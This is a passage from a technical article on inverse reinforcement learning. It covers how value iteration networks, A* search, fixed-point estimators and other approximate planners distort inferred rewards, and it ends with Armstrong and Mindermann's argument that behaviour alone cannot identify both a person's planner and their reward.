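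Shah and colleagues measure the mismatch by cross-entropy, which for a predicted policy $\hat\pi$ and an observed policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\pi, \pi) = -\sum_s \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \hat\pi(a|s)$$

This is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, using the demonstrator's probabilities in place of individual choices. If $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, the two stages are

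$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i, r_i),\, \pi_i\big), \qquad \hat r = \arg\min_{r} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(w, r),\, \pi_D\big)$$

The first stage adjusts the network's weights while the rewards stay fixed, and the second freezes those weights and adjusts only the reward. If both changed together, the observer could make a wrong reward fit the observed behavior by distorting the planner.

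The second step of the procedure already requires an exact planner. An observer who can solve the training tasks exactly could often infer the demonstrator's reward with that planner and skip the network. Training a network is worthwhile only if it can do something the exact planner can't, such as adapt to a demonstrator with unknown biases, which was the aim of Shah and colleagues. When they knew the rewards behind some of the demonstrator's behaviour, they trained the network directly on that behaviour instead of on simulated optimal policies.

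### Where planner error comes from

A reward can affect the plan only in cells that its value reaches within $K$ passes. Suppose a corridor has a goal at one end that gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there, and no other cell gives any reward. The discount is 0.9, every move succeeds, and each pass carries values one cell further.

| Passes | Value at the goal | 1 cell away | 2 cells away | 3 cells away |
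|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 2.44 | 1.54 | 0.73 |

With three passes, the network assigns a value of 0 to every move from a cell three steps from the goal, so it predicts that a person there will move at random, however large the reward is. If she walks straight to the goal, the observer can explain her first step only by placing some reward along the way. Cutting back-propagation short has a similar effect, but the planner's values are still correct and the true reward still fits the behaviour. When $K$ is too small, the true reward fits badly, so better optimisation doesn't help.

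Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, measured the effect of $K$ on 15-by-15 mazes. With 3-by-3 kernels, a VIN found a shortest path from 56 per cent of cells with five passes and from 93 per cent with 20. A larger kernel carries values further in each pass, and with 5-by-5 kernels the VIN reached 88 per cent with five passes.

More passes also make the network harder to train. At 30 passes with the small kernel, the share of cells with a shortest path fell back to 71 per cent, although extra sweeps can only improve value iteration itself. Lee and colleagues found that a VIN's performance fluctuated during training and was sensitive to its random starting weights and to small changes in the settings. In mazes where the agent has to turn before it can change direction, a VIN with 11-by-11 kernels scored 88 per cent at five passes and 22 per cent at 20, and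 its training diverged at 30. An observer therefore can't make the network reliable just by choosing a very large $K$.

Even perfect training can't make a network plan optimally if it has too few layers to express the reward or the transitions. Shah told Filan that his own VIN had been learning badly, so he tried to work out by hand which weights would make it plan optimally, and found that none could. After he added a convolutional layer to the part that represents the reward, suitable weights existed and the trained network worked much better. He also thought the horizon in his set-up was too short for the network to match value iteration exactly.

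An extra layer can matter when a reward is behind a wall. A single convolution only adds up its inputs, so it can add for a reward and subtract for a wall, but it can't cancel the reward only where a wall blocks the way to it. Two layers with a nonlinear step between them can make the reward's effect depend on whether a wall blocks it.

A network can also plan well on its training tasks and badly on others. In Shah's experiments the transition probabilities were the same in every gridworld, and the network learned a version of them in its weights. If an observer froze such a network and used it on a more slippery floor, it would keep planning for the old one. The "east" kernel above would still give the intended cell a weight of 0.72 even if the move succeeded only half the time.

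The search for a reward can take the network outside its training tasks. Suppose the observer trained it on worlds with a few isolated rewards. Gradient descent changes whichever numbers reduce the mismatch, so it may try rewards with small positive and negative values in every cell. The network may plan badly for such rewards because it wasn't trained on them. If an error in the network makes one of them produce the demonstrator's policy, the observer may accept that reward, even though exact planning with it would lead to quite different behaviour.

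### Why a correct policy is not enough

Filan asked Shah why he had trained the network when he had already found weights that made it plan optimally. Shah replied that the hand-set weights gave the right policy but not the right values. As he remembered it, when up was the best move, the network might value it at 3.3 and left at 3.25.

A robot that always takes the best action would still go up, so the problem would not affect its choice. But under Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$, the network's gap of 0.05 implies that the demonstrator chooses up over left only 51 per cent of the time. If she actually does so 95 per cent of the time, the correct gap is 2.94.

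An observer who infers a reward through this network changes the reward until the gaps match the behaviour. Suppose a person faces two separate decisions. In one she can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a café, and in the other she can take 1 now or wait one step for a park. The café and the park are each worth 2 to her, and her discount is 0.9. Each gap is then 0.8, and she waits 69 per cent of the time in both cases. The network computes the café's gap correctly but shrinks the park's to a sixteenth of its true size, or 0.05. To reproduce the 69 per cent, the observer has to solve

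$$\frac{0.9\,y - 1}{16} = 0.8$$

for the park's reward $y$, which gives 15.3. The estimate for the café is still 2. This network picks the better option in both decisions whatever the rewards are, so a test of its best actions would give it a perfect score. It nevertheless leads the observer to conclude that the person values the park more than seven times as much as the café.

If the network shrank every gap by the same factor, the effect would be the same as using the wrong $\beta$, and the observer could correct it by rescaling the whole reward. Rescaling cannot correct errors that vary from place to place.

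Training on the best action alone can cause the opposite error. The cross-entropy keeps falling as the network's probability for the best action approaches 1, so training tends to exaggerate the gaps. If the park's gap were ten times too large, the observer would infer a reward of 1.2 instead of 2. An observer can avoid this by training the network on the full probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational policy, since the loss that Shah and colleagues use accepts probabilities as well as single actions.

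The usual measures of success for path-planning networks do not detect errors that barely delay the route but still matter in reward inference. On the 28-by-28 maps of Tamar and colleagues, the value iteration network (VIN) chose the wrong action 11 per cent of the time, and one of the image-recognition networks did so only 9 per cent of the time. The VIN still reached the goal far more often, because its mistakes fell in less important parts of the route. That suits route-finding, but in reward inference the observer treats every step as evidence about what the demonstrator wants, including steps where a mistake would hardly have delayed her.

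### Rover-IRL

In *Rover-IRL*, Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme used a modified VIN to infer rewards from routes across Mars. The small rocks that had damaged the Curiosity rover's wheels can't be seen from orbit, but they may occur together with minerals or terrain features that are visible. Routes that avoid such terrain therefore help identify which parts of an orbital image a planner should treat as dangerous.

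Pflueger and colleagues set the transitions by hand, assuming that the rover always reaches the neighbouring cell it aims for. They trained only the network that turns an image into a reward. The planning layers had no trainable weights, so imperfect training could not degrade them. In effect, Rover-IRL unrolls value iteration for $K$ sweeps and back-propagates through them to the reward network.

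Max-pooling made this difficult because it passes on only the value of the best action, so the gradient reaches only the terrain along routes that the planner currently rates highest. Suppose an expert drives south around a crater while the planner rates the northern route higher. Even from the expert's first cell to the south, the planner's best continuation may be to turn back north, in which case the gradient contains almost no information about the terrain further along the southern route.

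Pflueger and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average of the action values, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a|s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Every action now contributes to the gradient. They call the result a soft value iteration network, but it solves a different problem from soft value iteration. For action values of 1 and 1.8, the network's softmax-weighted average is 1.55, below the maximum, whereas the log-sum-exp used in soft value iteration is always above it. The average includes no bonus for variety, so it describes a person who expects to choose at random some of the time and gains nothing from it.

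The average can also fall when an option improves. If two options are worth 0 and 3, the average is 2.86. Raising the worse option to 0.5 lowers the average to 2.81, because the person now chooses that option more often. The proof that soft value iteration converges to a single solution therefore does not apply to this update.

Pflueger and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 maps of 32 by 32 cells, with about 50 shortest paths on each. The soft network's best action matched the demonstrated one on 89 per cent of steps, while a standard VIN levelled off at 70 to 75 per cent. A perfect score was impossible because many maps had several equally short paths, and the network could not predict which one the demonstrator would take. Even with 64 passes, the planner sometimes chose clearly wrong actions in distant corners of a map that the goal's value had not reached.

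Pflueger and colleagues then used 9,010 tiles of terrain from Jezero Crater on Mars, with routes from a tool based on rules written by expert rover drivers. The network matched about 75 per cent of the steps. Some of its routes seemed to avoid rough ground that the tool had missed, though they based this on inspecting examples and said it needed further study.

These figures measure agreement with the demonstrated actions. Pflueger and colleagues did not compare the inferred reward with a true one, and many rewards can produce the same route. The results show that observers can use a VIN to infer a reward that predicts an expert's driving, but not how well that reward would work for a rover with different wheels or ways of moving.

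### Later networks

Most later work has tried to make the VIN a better path-finder. Lee and colleagues replaced max-pooling with an LSTM, a standard memory unit whose gates control how much of the previous state it keeps at each pass. Their gated path planning network trained more reliably than the VIN and needed fewer passes. With only 10,000 training mazes, it found shortest paths from 97.8 per cent of cells, against 90.3 per cent for the VIN. Its lead was wider with less data, although Lee and colleagues had expected the VIN's close resemblance to value iteration to help most when data was scarce.

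The gated network is still differentiable, so an observer could infer rewards through it in the same way. But its internal numbers no longer have to be values. Comparing a VIN's intermediate values with those from exact value iteration can help locate an error, and an LSTM's memory can't be checked this way.

Zhao and colleagues applied implicit differentiation, which computes the gradient from the final values alone, to several of these networks. On 49-by-49 mazes, their variant of the gated network ran out of memory at 50 passes on an 11-gigabyte graphics card. The implicit version ran for 80 passes and reached a near-perfect success rate. The plain VIN did not become more accurate, and in planning robot-arm movements on a 36-by-36 grid, its average success rate fell from 75 to 56 per cent.

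In *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning*, Nie, Gao and colleagues (2021) addressed the VIN's inability to represent walls by training a small network to predict where each action would lead from the patch of map around each cell. These predictions serve as the kernel for that cell. The reward is 10 at the goal and −0.5 everywhere else, and the planning layers have no trainable parameters. The result is close to ordinary value iteration with learned transition probabilities.

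In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also gave each cell its own kernel, and increased the number of passes to 5,000. To train such a deep network, they compared its policy with the correct one at intermediate passes as well as at the end, but only once there had been enough passes to cover the route. This requires knowing the length of the shortest route for every training example. They also forced the weights in each kernel to be positive and sum to 1, as probabilities do. Without that constraint, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task.

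In the same study, a VIN solved 68 per cent of 35-by-35 mazes when the shortest route was at most 100 steps, and none when it was longer. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the VIN's limited depth and single kernel. Their training data also contained many more short routes than long ones.

| Network | Tested on | Result | Plain VIN in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value iteration network (Rover-IRL) | Inferring rewards, scored by matching actions | 89% of steps matched | 70–75% |
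| Gated path planning network, 2018 | Choosing paths, 15-by-15 mazes | 99.2% of paths optimal | 93.9% |
| Capability iteration network, 2021 | Choosing paths, 45-by-45 mazes | 99.0% of paths optimal | 63.3% |
| Gated network with implicit differentiation, 2022 | Choosing paths from first-person images | 98.9% reached the goal | 66.1% |
| 5,000-layer network, 2024 | Choosing paths of 1,200 to 1,800 steps | 88.7% reached the goal | 0% |

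The networks with a separate kernel for each cell look the most promising for reward inference. If the kernel accounts for the wall, the reward doesn't need to account for it, so the observer is less likely to mistake an obstacle for something the person dislikes. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tried reward inference, and both scored their networks on whether the path reached the goal and how long it was.

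Each task in the path-finding tests also has a single goal, so a planner can find the shortest path without comparing two rewards. To infer how much someone likes a café, an observer needs a planner that predicts how often that person would pass a nearer café to reach it, for every pair of values the observer might assign to the two cafés.

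## Planning when the problem is too large to solve exactly

Exact planning computes a value for every state, which soon requires too much computation as the number of states grows. An observer can keep most of an exact planner and approximate only the part that doesn't scale, such as the table of values, rather than use a network for all the planning. Planner error then comes from the approximated part, and different approximations distort the inferred reward differently.

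### Searching only the promising states

A driver choosing between two turnings doesn't need a value for every street in the country. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, takes advantage of this by always extending the route with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If that estimate is never too high, A* finds the lowest-cost route, usually after examining only part of the map.

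*Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments* (Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, 2020) uses A* as the planner for inferring rewards from a robot's routes. It works with costs, which are negated rewards. In state $x$, $Q(x,u)$ is the cost of taking action $u$ and then following the lowest-cost path to the goal. The demonstrator chooses $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{-Q(x,u)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. As in the original Bayesian IRL, the $Q$ values do not account for this randomness.

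To improve the costs, the observer needs to know how $Q$ responds to each of them. Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu_\tau(s,a)$ be the number of times that path $\tau$ uses that action there. Then

$$Q(x,u) = \min_{\tau} \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\mu_\tau(s,a)$$

where the minimum is over all paths that start with $u$ and end at the goal. A small enough change in the costs leaves the cheapest path $\tau_u$ the same, so only the costs along it matter:

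$$\frac{\partial Q(x,u)}{\partial c(s,a)} = \mu_{\tau_u}(s,a)$$

The derivative is 1 for each step on the optimal path and 0 everywhere else. A* has already found that path, so the observer doesn't need to back-propagate through any planning layers. If two paths tie for optimal, the derivative doesn't exist, but the observer can use the step counts from either path as a subgradient.

Suppose the demonstrator took action $u^*$. Applying the chain rule to the loss $-\log \pi(u^*|x)$ gives

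$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c(s,a)} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\mu_{\tau_{u^*}}(s,a) - \sum_u \pi(u|x)\,\mu_{\tau_u}(s,a)\Big]$$

This is a difference in visits, as in maximum-entropy IRL, except that a single path represents everything that could follow each action. The formula in Wang et al. has the opposite sign, so an observer who followed it literally would increase the cost of the demonstrator's route at every update.

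For example, suppose a person can walk to work along four blocks of park or three blocks of street. The observer starts with a cost of 1 for every block, and with $\alpha = 1$ the planner gives the park route a probability of 0.27. The person walks through the park. The gradient is then 0.73 for each park block and −0.73 for each street block. If all park blocks share one cost and all street blocks share another, the two gradients are 2.92 and −2.19. Subtracting a tenth of each gradient from its cost lowers the park's cost to 0.71 per block and raises the street's to 1.22. The probability of the park route rises to 0.70.

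The planning here is exact, but the gradient gives no information about places off the lowest-cost paths. If two routes through different parks have equal cost, a single update lowers the cost of only one of them. Observing the whole walk reduces this problem because each later choice provides another gradient.

A more serious limitation is that every action must have only one possible outcome. If someone keeps well away from a cliff edge because she could slip, the observer has to explain her detour by giving the edge itself a large negative reward, much as a VIN gives walls a negative reward.

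### How well the A* planner worked

In all the experiments, the robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, but the demonstrations came from a shortest-path algorithm that had the complete map. The baseline was DeepMaxEnt, the neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, which ran value iteration over every cell. A test counted as a success if the robot reached the goal within twice the demonstrator's number of steps.

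The first tests used random obstacles. *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations* (2020), by the same three researchers, extended the robot's map from free and blocked cells to categories such as cars and pavements. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, 2020) then tested the extended map on grids with lawn, lava and walls, and in a driving simulator, in a town that was not in the training data.

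| Test | A* planner | DeepMaxEnt |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 16 by 16 | 96.7% | 90.9% |
| Obstacles, 100 by 100 | 90.1% | 31.1% |
| Lawn, lava and walls, 16 by 16 | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Lawn, lava and walls, 64 by 64 | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Driving simulator, 256 by 256 | 93% | 89% |

These differences don't isolate the effect of the planner, because the A* method also combined the robot's successive scans into a map and DeepMaxEnt did not. Wang and colleagues credit the map for the large gap on the 100-by-100 grids.

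One of their variants shows that the success rate is a poor measure of the reward. It used fixed costs of 1 for open ground and 100 for obstacles instead of learning them. It reached the goal on every 100-by-100 map but predicted only 42 per cent of the demonstrator's moves. The version that learned its costs predicted 95 per cent but reached the goal less often.

In the lawn and lava tests, the learned costs could be compared directly with the demonstrator's true costs, which were 0.5 for lawn, 1 for empty ground, 10 for lava and 100 for walls. Wang and colleagues show examples in which the learned costs are higher for lava and walls and lower for lawn, but they don't report how close the learned values were to the true ones.

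The gain in speed is clearer. On a 100-by-100 map, A* planned in 0.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while value iteration took 14 milliseconds on a graphics card.

### The nested fixed point and its shortcut

A* needs a goal state to search for, but a shop manager who decides each day how much stock to order has none. She also can't predict demand with certainty. Economists estimate rewards in problems like hers with the nested fixed-point method, which John Rust introduced in the 1980s. The method adds no planning error, but its inner loop has to solve the soft Bellman equation completely for every trial reward.

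Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993. The observer first estimates the demonstrator's policy by counting how often she makes each choice in each state. The value of following a known policy satisfies a linear equation,

$$V = U_\theta + \gamma F V$$

where $U_\theta$ is the average immediate reward under the observed policy plus the bonus for varied choices, and $F$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under that policy. The equation contains no maximum or log-sum-exp, because the observer already knows what the demonstrator chooses.

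The shortcut is especially useful if the reward is a weighted sum of features. The observer solves the equation once for each feature and once for the bonus, and can then calculate the values for any set of weights by weighting the feature solutions and adding them to the bonus solution. Ten features require eleven solutions, however many sets of weights the observer tries.

The error now comes from the counts. If a manager faced the same stock level ten times and ordered nothing each time, the counts give every other order size a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the observer has to smooth the counts, which affects the estimated reward. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy by Aguirregabiria and Mira, who use the first estimate of the reward to compute a better policy and then estimate the reward again. If repeating these steps converges, it produces the same estimate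 as the nested method.

The shortcut loses much of its advantage when the reward is a neural network. Oğuz and Bray (2026) point out in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the observer then has to solve the linear equation again for every trial reward. The shortcut is free of nested planning, as economists commonly describe it, only when the reward is linear in its parameters.

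### Replacing the table of values with a network

Another way to reduce the cost of the inner loop is to store the values in a network. This network has a narrower job than a value iteration network. It learns the values for one problem, and it learns them from the Bellman equation instead of from examples of good plans. If $V_\phi$ is the network's estimate, its average squared Bellman error is

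$$\text{BE}(\phi,\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[V_\phi(s_i) - \log\sum_a e^{\,r_\theta(s_i,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s_i,a)V_\phi(s')}\Big]^2$$

The sum covers a sample of $N$ states, so the observer no longer has to visit every state. Random draws of the next state can also replace the inner sum over $s'$.

An observer could train the network to convergence for each trial reward, which would keep the nested structure. Rawat and Rust describe an alternative by Luo and Sang (2024) that adjusts the reward and the network together to maximise

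$$\log \mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) - \lambda\,\text{BE}(\phi,\theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty for violating the Bellman equation. If $\lambda$ is too small, the value network can fit choices that the reward should explain.

In the game of staying or leaving, a demonstrator who stays 90 per cent of the time has log odds of 2.197, which must equal $r + 0.9V$. The correct solution is $r = 0.125$ and $V = 2.303$. Without a penalty on Bellman error, $r = 2.197$ and $V = 0$ fits the choices just as well, as if the player had no interest in future rounds. Even a small Bellman error can distort the reward. If the network returns a value of 2.2 instead of 2.303, the inferred reward is 0.217, which is 74 per cent too high.

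Training can also be unstable. The network may settle into one of many local solutions, and a small change in the reward can move it to a different one, making the estimated values jump. This makes it hard to calculate the derivative of the values with respect to the reward. Rawat and Rust report that Nguyen (2025) found a fast way to compute that derivative in a related estimator. Nguyen also measured each state's Bellman error relative to that of a reference state. When every action leads to another decision, adding the same amount to all the values doesn't change any choices, so the network only has to learn the differences between them.

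The network has to grow with the amount of data for the estimates to converge on the true reward. Even then, the values must be smooth enough for a network of practical size to approximate them. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that every algorithm faces a minimum amount of computation in the worst case. With three continuous state variables and one continuous choice, halving the permitted error can multiply that minimum by 128.

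### Taking the reward out of the fixed point

Oğuz and Bray keep exact linear equations but arrange them so that the observer solves them before trying any rewards. They call this an unnested fixed-point estimator.

Their method also begins with the observed choice probabilities $\hat P$. If $b$ is a reference action, the log odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ must equal the difference in their values:

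$$\ln\frac{\hat P(a|s)}{\hat P(b|s)} = r_\theta(s,a) - r_\theta(s,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,b)\big]V(s')$$

There is one such equation for each state and each action other than $b$. Checking all of them would require the whole of $V$, which changes with the reward. Oğuz and Bray instead multiply each equation by a random weight and add them all together. Since the values appear only in multiples and sums, they collapse into a single weighted total, $w^\top V$. Substituting the solution of the linear equation for $V$ gives

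$$w^\top V = w^\top (I-\gamma F)^{-1}U_\theta = \lambda^\top U_\theta, \qquad \text{where } \lambda = w + \gamma F^\top\lambda$$

The vector $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the reward, so the observer solves for it once and can then test any reward by computing $U_\theta$ and multiplying it by $\lambda$. A single weighted total can't determine many parameters, so the observer repeats the process with more sets of random weights than the reward has parameters. The estimate is the reward that minimizes the sum of the totals' squared gaps from balance.

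Like the matrix in maximum-entropy IRL, $\lambda$ counts discounted visits. In the game, the demonstrator continues with probability 0.9 and the discount is 0.9, so a weight of 1 gives $\lambda = 1/(1-0.81) = 5.26$. The bonus for varied choices is 0.325 per round, which makes the value of the game $V = 5.26\,(0.9r + 0.325)$. The log odds equation is then

$$2.197 = r + 0.9 \times 5.26\,(0.9r + 0.325)$$

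and its solution is $r = 0.125$. The nested procedure needed four updates, each with its own run of soft value iteration, to get close to this.

Errors in the estimated choice probabilities pass into the reward, as they do with Hotz and Miller's shortcut. The random weights also discard some information. Oğuz and Bray recover it in a second stage, which uses the first estimate to choose better weights. They prove that, with enough data, the second stage is as accurate as maximum likelihood for an observer who estimates the transition probabilities beforehand.

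The estimators were tested on a simulated grocery store whose manager decides how much stock to order. The cost of holding stock varied irregularly with demand, the amount of the product in stock and the space taken by other products. A network of about 90 parameters represented this cost in the reward, and the data contained just over a million decisions.

In a version with 5,400 states, the preparatory equations took 872 seconds, and each search for a reward took about another 20 seconds. With the same optimiser, the nested method averaged five days per search. That average is too low, because Oğuz and Bray stopped any run that reached seven days, and 62 per cent of the nested runs at this size had not converged by then.

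The speed matters because between 80 and 86 per cent of searches, depending on the estimator, had an error at least 50 per cent larger than the best run with the same settings. Oğuz and Bray calculate that if 80 per cent of searches fail in this way, an observer needs at least 21 starting points to have a 99 per cent chance of one adequate result. At the 85 per cent they report for the unnested estimator, the observer needs 29, but the extra eight searches take less than three minutes.

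The best unnested estimate explained 97.7 per cent of the variation in the true holding costs, compared with 95.4 per cent for the best nested estimate. With 540 states, the nested method did better, explaining 98.2 per cent compared with 97.3 per cent for the unnested method. Oğuz and Bray picked these estimates by comparing each run with the true costs, which a real observer can't do. The simulated manager also planned exactly as the estimators assumed, so the test measures computation and sampling error but not misspecification.

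An older alternative treats the values as extra unknowns that must satisfy the Bellman equation only at the end of the search. It also avoids an inner loop, but in the 540-state test the best of its 600 runs explained only 57.8 per cent of the variation.

With unnesting, the observer solves the equations less often, but the equations are just as large. Each $\lambda$ still has one entry for every state, so the method doesn't help when there are too many states to list.

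### Learning from recorded transitions

An observer may also lack the transition probabilities needed for planning. A reader of a serial novel decides whether to continue partly based on what she expects in the next chapter, and nobody can write down the probability of every possible chapter. Several recent methods instead use recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed.

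In GLADIUS, a method of Kang and colleagues (2025) that Rawat and Rust describe, one network estimates $Q$, the value of each action, and another estimates the average value of the next state. The soft Bellman equation then gives the reward by subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,|\,s,a\big]$$

The second network corrects for randomness in the transitions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and the discount is 0.9. The discounted average is 4.5, but each recorded transition gives either 0 or 9, so even a perfect estimate of $Q$ differs from every recorded value by 4.5. A single network could reduce this error by wrongly assigning the two next states the same value. In GLADIUS, the second network estimates their average value separately, so the method can subtract the part of the error that comes from chance.

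Subtraction makes the reward sensitive to small errors in either network. If $Q$ is 50 and the discounted next value is 49, the reward is 1, but if the estimate of the next value is 1 per cent too low, the reward becomes 1.49. GLADIUS also needs the reward of one action in each state, as exact planners do when they have data from only one environment. Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the right answer if the networks can represent the true values.

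Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) instead combine Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of each state towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. They approximate the values by weighted sums of functions chosen in advance, so whatever those functions can't represent becomes error in the estimated reward. A correction step makes the reward estimate less sensitive to small errors in the approximated values. They acknowledge that the older methods make better use of the data when the observer knows the form of the transition probabilities.

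A third possibility is to learn a world model from the records and sample from it. Khwaja and Srivastava (2025) combine temporal-difference learning with simulation, estimating a value from the average outcome of many simulated paths. Simulating four times as many paths halves the sampling error but does not correct mistakes in the world model. If the learned model wrongly gives each stay a 5 per cent chance of ending the game, the observer infers a reward of 0.229 for staying instead of 0.125, however many games the computer simulates.

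Adversarial methods replace complete planning with small improvements to a policy. They train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and adjust the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. The discriminator's output can serve as a reward, but it depends on the environment as well as on what the demonstrator wants. Fu and colleagues (2018) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of its legs, a reward from the standard adversarial method was useless. The robot learned to crawl with a reward from their method, which separates the reward from the part that depends on the environment.

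The separation is guaranteed only when outcomes are certain and the reward depends on the state alone. For readers of serial fiction, the reward also depends on the action, since reading a chapter takes time or money and leaving takes neither. A 2026 study by Lee and co-authors, which Rawat and Rust also cover, avoids this problem by setting the reward for leaving to zero. Their model's state includes the text of the chapters. They used the inferred rewards to predict how readers would respond to different prices, and concluded that publishers should charge for the most engaging chapters and leave weaker ones free.

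### Route preferences in Google Maps

In the Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. All 360 million parameters are in the reward model, and the planner is a conventional algorithm.

Receding horizon inverse planning allows for random choices over a limited number of steps, called the horizon, and assumes the highest-reward route from there to the destination. Finding that route is an ordinary shortest-path problem, which takes far less computation than soft value iteration over a whole road network. Lengthening the horizon makes the planner more like maximum-entropy IRL but slower.

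The approximation affects the value of having a choice of routes later. Suppose one junction leads to a single good route and another leads to two separate routes that are just as good. With $\beta = 1$, soft value iteration gives the second junction a value that is higher by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A shortest-path search gives both junctions the same value. If drivers prefer the second junction and the choice of routes lies beyond the horizon, the observer can explain their preference only by a higher reward for the roads leading to it.

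The reported improvement in route quality is strong evidence that the reward predicts which routes people take. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because the recommendations used the same road network as the data, where a wrong reward can still lead to good recommendations.

| Method | What the observer must know | What is approximated | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* with subgradients | The goal, and a certain outcome for every action | The gradient, which covers only the cheapest paths | Driving grid of 65,536 cells |
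| Nested fixed point | All states and their transition probabilities | Nothing in the planning | 5,400 states, with 38% of runs converging within a week |
| Neural value approximation | Transition probabilities | The values | No size given by Rawat and Rust |
| Unnested fixed point | All states and their transition probabilities | The demonstrator's policy, estimated from choice counts | 5,400 states in simulation, with every run finishing |
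| GLADIUS | Recorded transitions, and one action's reward in each state | Action values and average next values | No size given by Rawat and Rust |
| Adversarial IRL | Recorded transitions, and the reward for leaving | The policy and the reward | Readers' choices, with chapter text as part of the state |
| Receding horizon planning | The road network and each trip's destination | Random choices beyond the horizon | 110 million trips, 360 million reward parameters |

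## Learning the demonstrator's bias and reward together

Every method so far, including the one behind Google Maps, depends on an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. That assumption is hard to get right for real people, because they have many biases and nobody has a full list of them. Shah and colleagues describe several that would change a person's route across a grid. An overconfident person takes the short path beside a hazard because she underestimates the chance of slipping. A myopic person goes to the nearest reward and never notices a larger one further away. People who overweight rewards that are almost within reach can be naive or sophisticated. A naive person sets out for the large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way, while a sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier route around it.

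To correct for a bias, an observer needs to know how large its effect is in each case, as well as which bias it is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

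An observer can describe bias with a few adjustable parameters, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does for language models. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the whole planner from behaviour, so that the observer would not have to guess which biases to include. They accept that an observer who already knows the biases should use that knowledge.

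### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour cannot determine the planner and the reward together. For any policy $\pi$, let $D'$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $D'(w,r) = \pi$ for every reward $r$, so the behaviour is compatible with every reward.

More data cannot help, because the proof already gives the observer the complete policy. Watching the person in other environments, which can help when the planner is known, doesn't help here, because the planner could be a table that lists what she does in each one. Bayesian inference runs into the same problem. To calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward, the observer has to average over planners:

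$$P(\pi|r) = \sum_{D} P(\pi|r,D)\,P(D)$$

The last term is the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour, and the behaviour cannot supply it.

The most dangerous wrong answer reverses the sign of the reward. If $D$ is the demonstrator's planner, define $D'(w,r) = D(w,-r)$. Then $D'(w,-r^*) = D(w,r^*)$, so someone who seeks high values of $r^*$ behaves exactly like someone who seeks low values of $-r^*$. In the earlier example, a person who can have a reward of 1 now or 2 after one step waits 69 per cent of the time. A planner that favours low values, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{-Q}$, also waits 69 per cent of the time if the rewards are −1 and −2. An assistant that inferred those negative rewards would try to prevent her from getting either option.

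Opposite rewards can also explain the same action when each is paired with an ordinary way of thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have inferred that Bob probably has the weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the stronger cards. The two rewards are exact negatives in this hand, and both explain the call. Her behaviour in other hands would help tell them apart, but only because we already make assumptions about how people think.

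The sign flip also limits how well any assistant can do without further assumptions. An assistant's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible. This is because its regret under $r$ and its regret under $-r$ always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose a person values a café at 1 and a park at −1, or the reverse, so the gap is 2. An assistant that takes her to the café has a regret of either 0 or 2, and one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases.

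### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

A planner that ignores the reward looks contrived, so a natural remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. For any policy $\pi$, they construct three planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate, that reproduce it.

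| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does |
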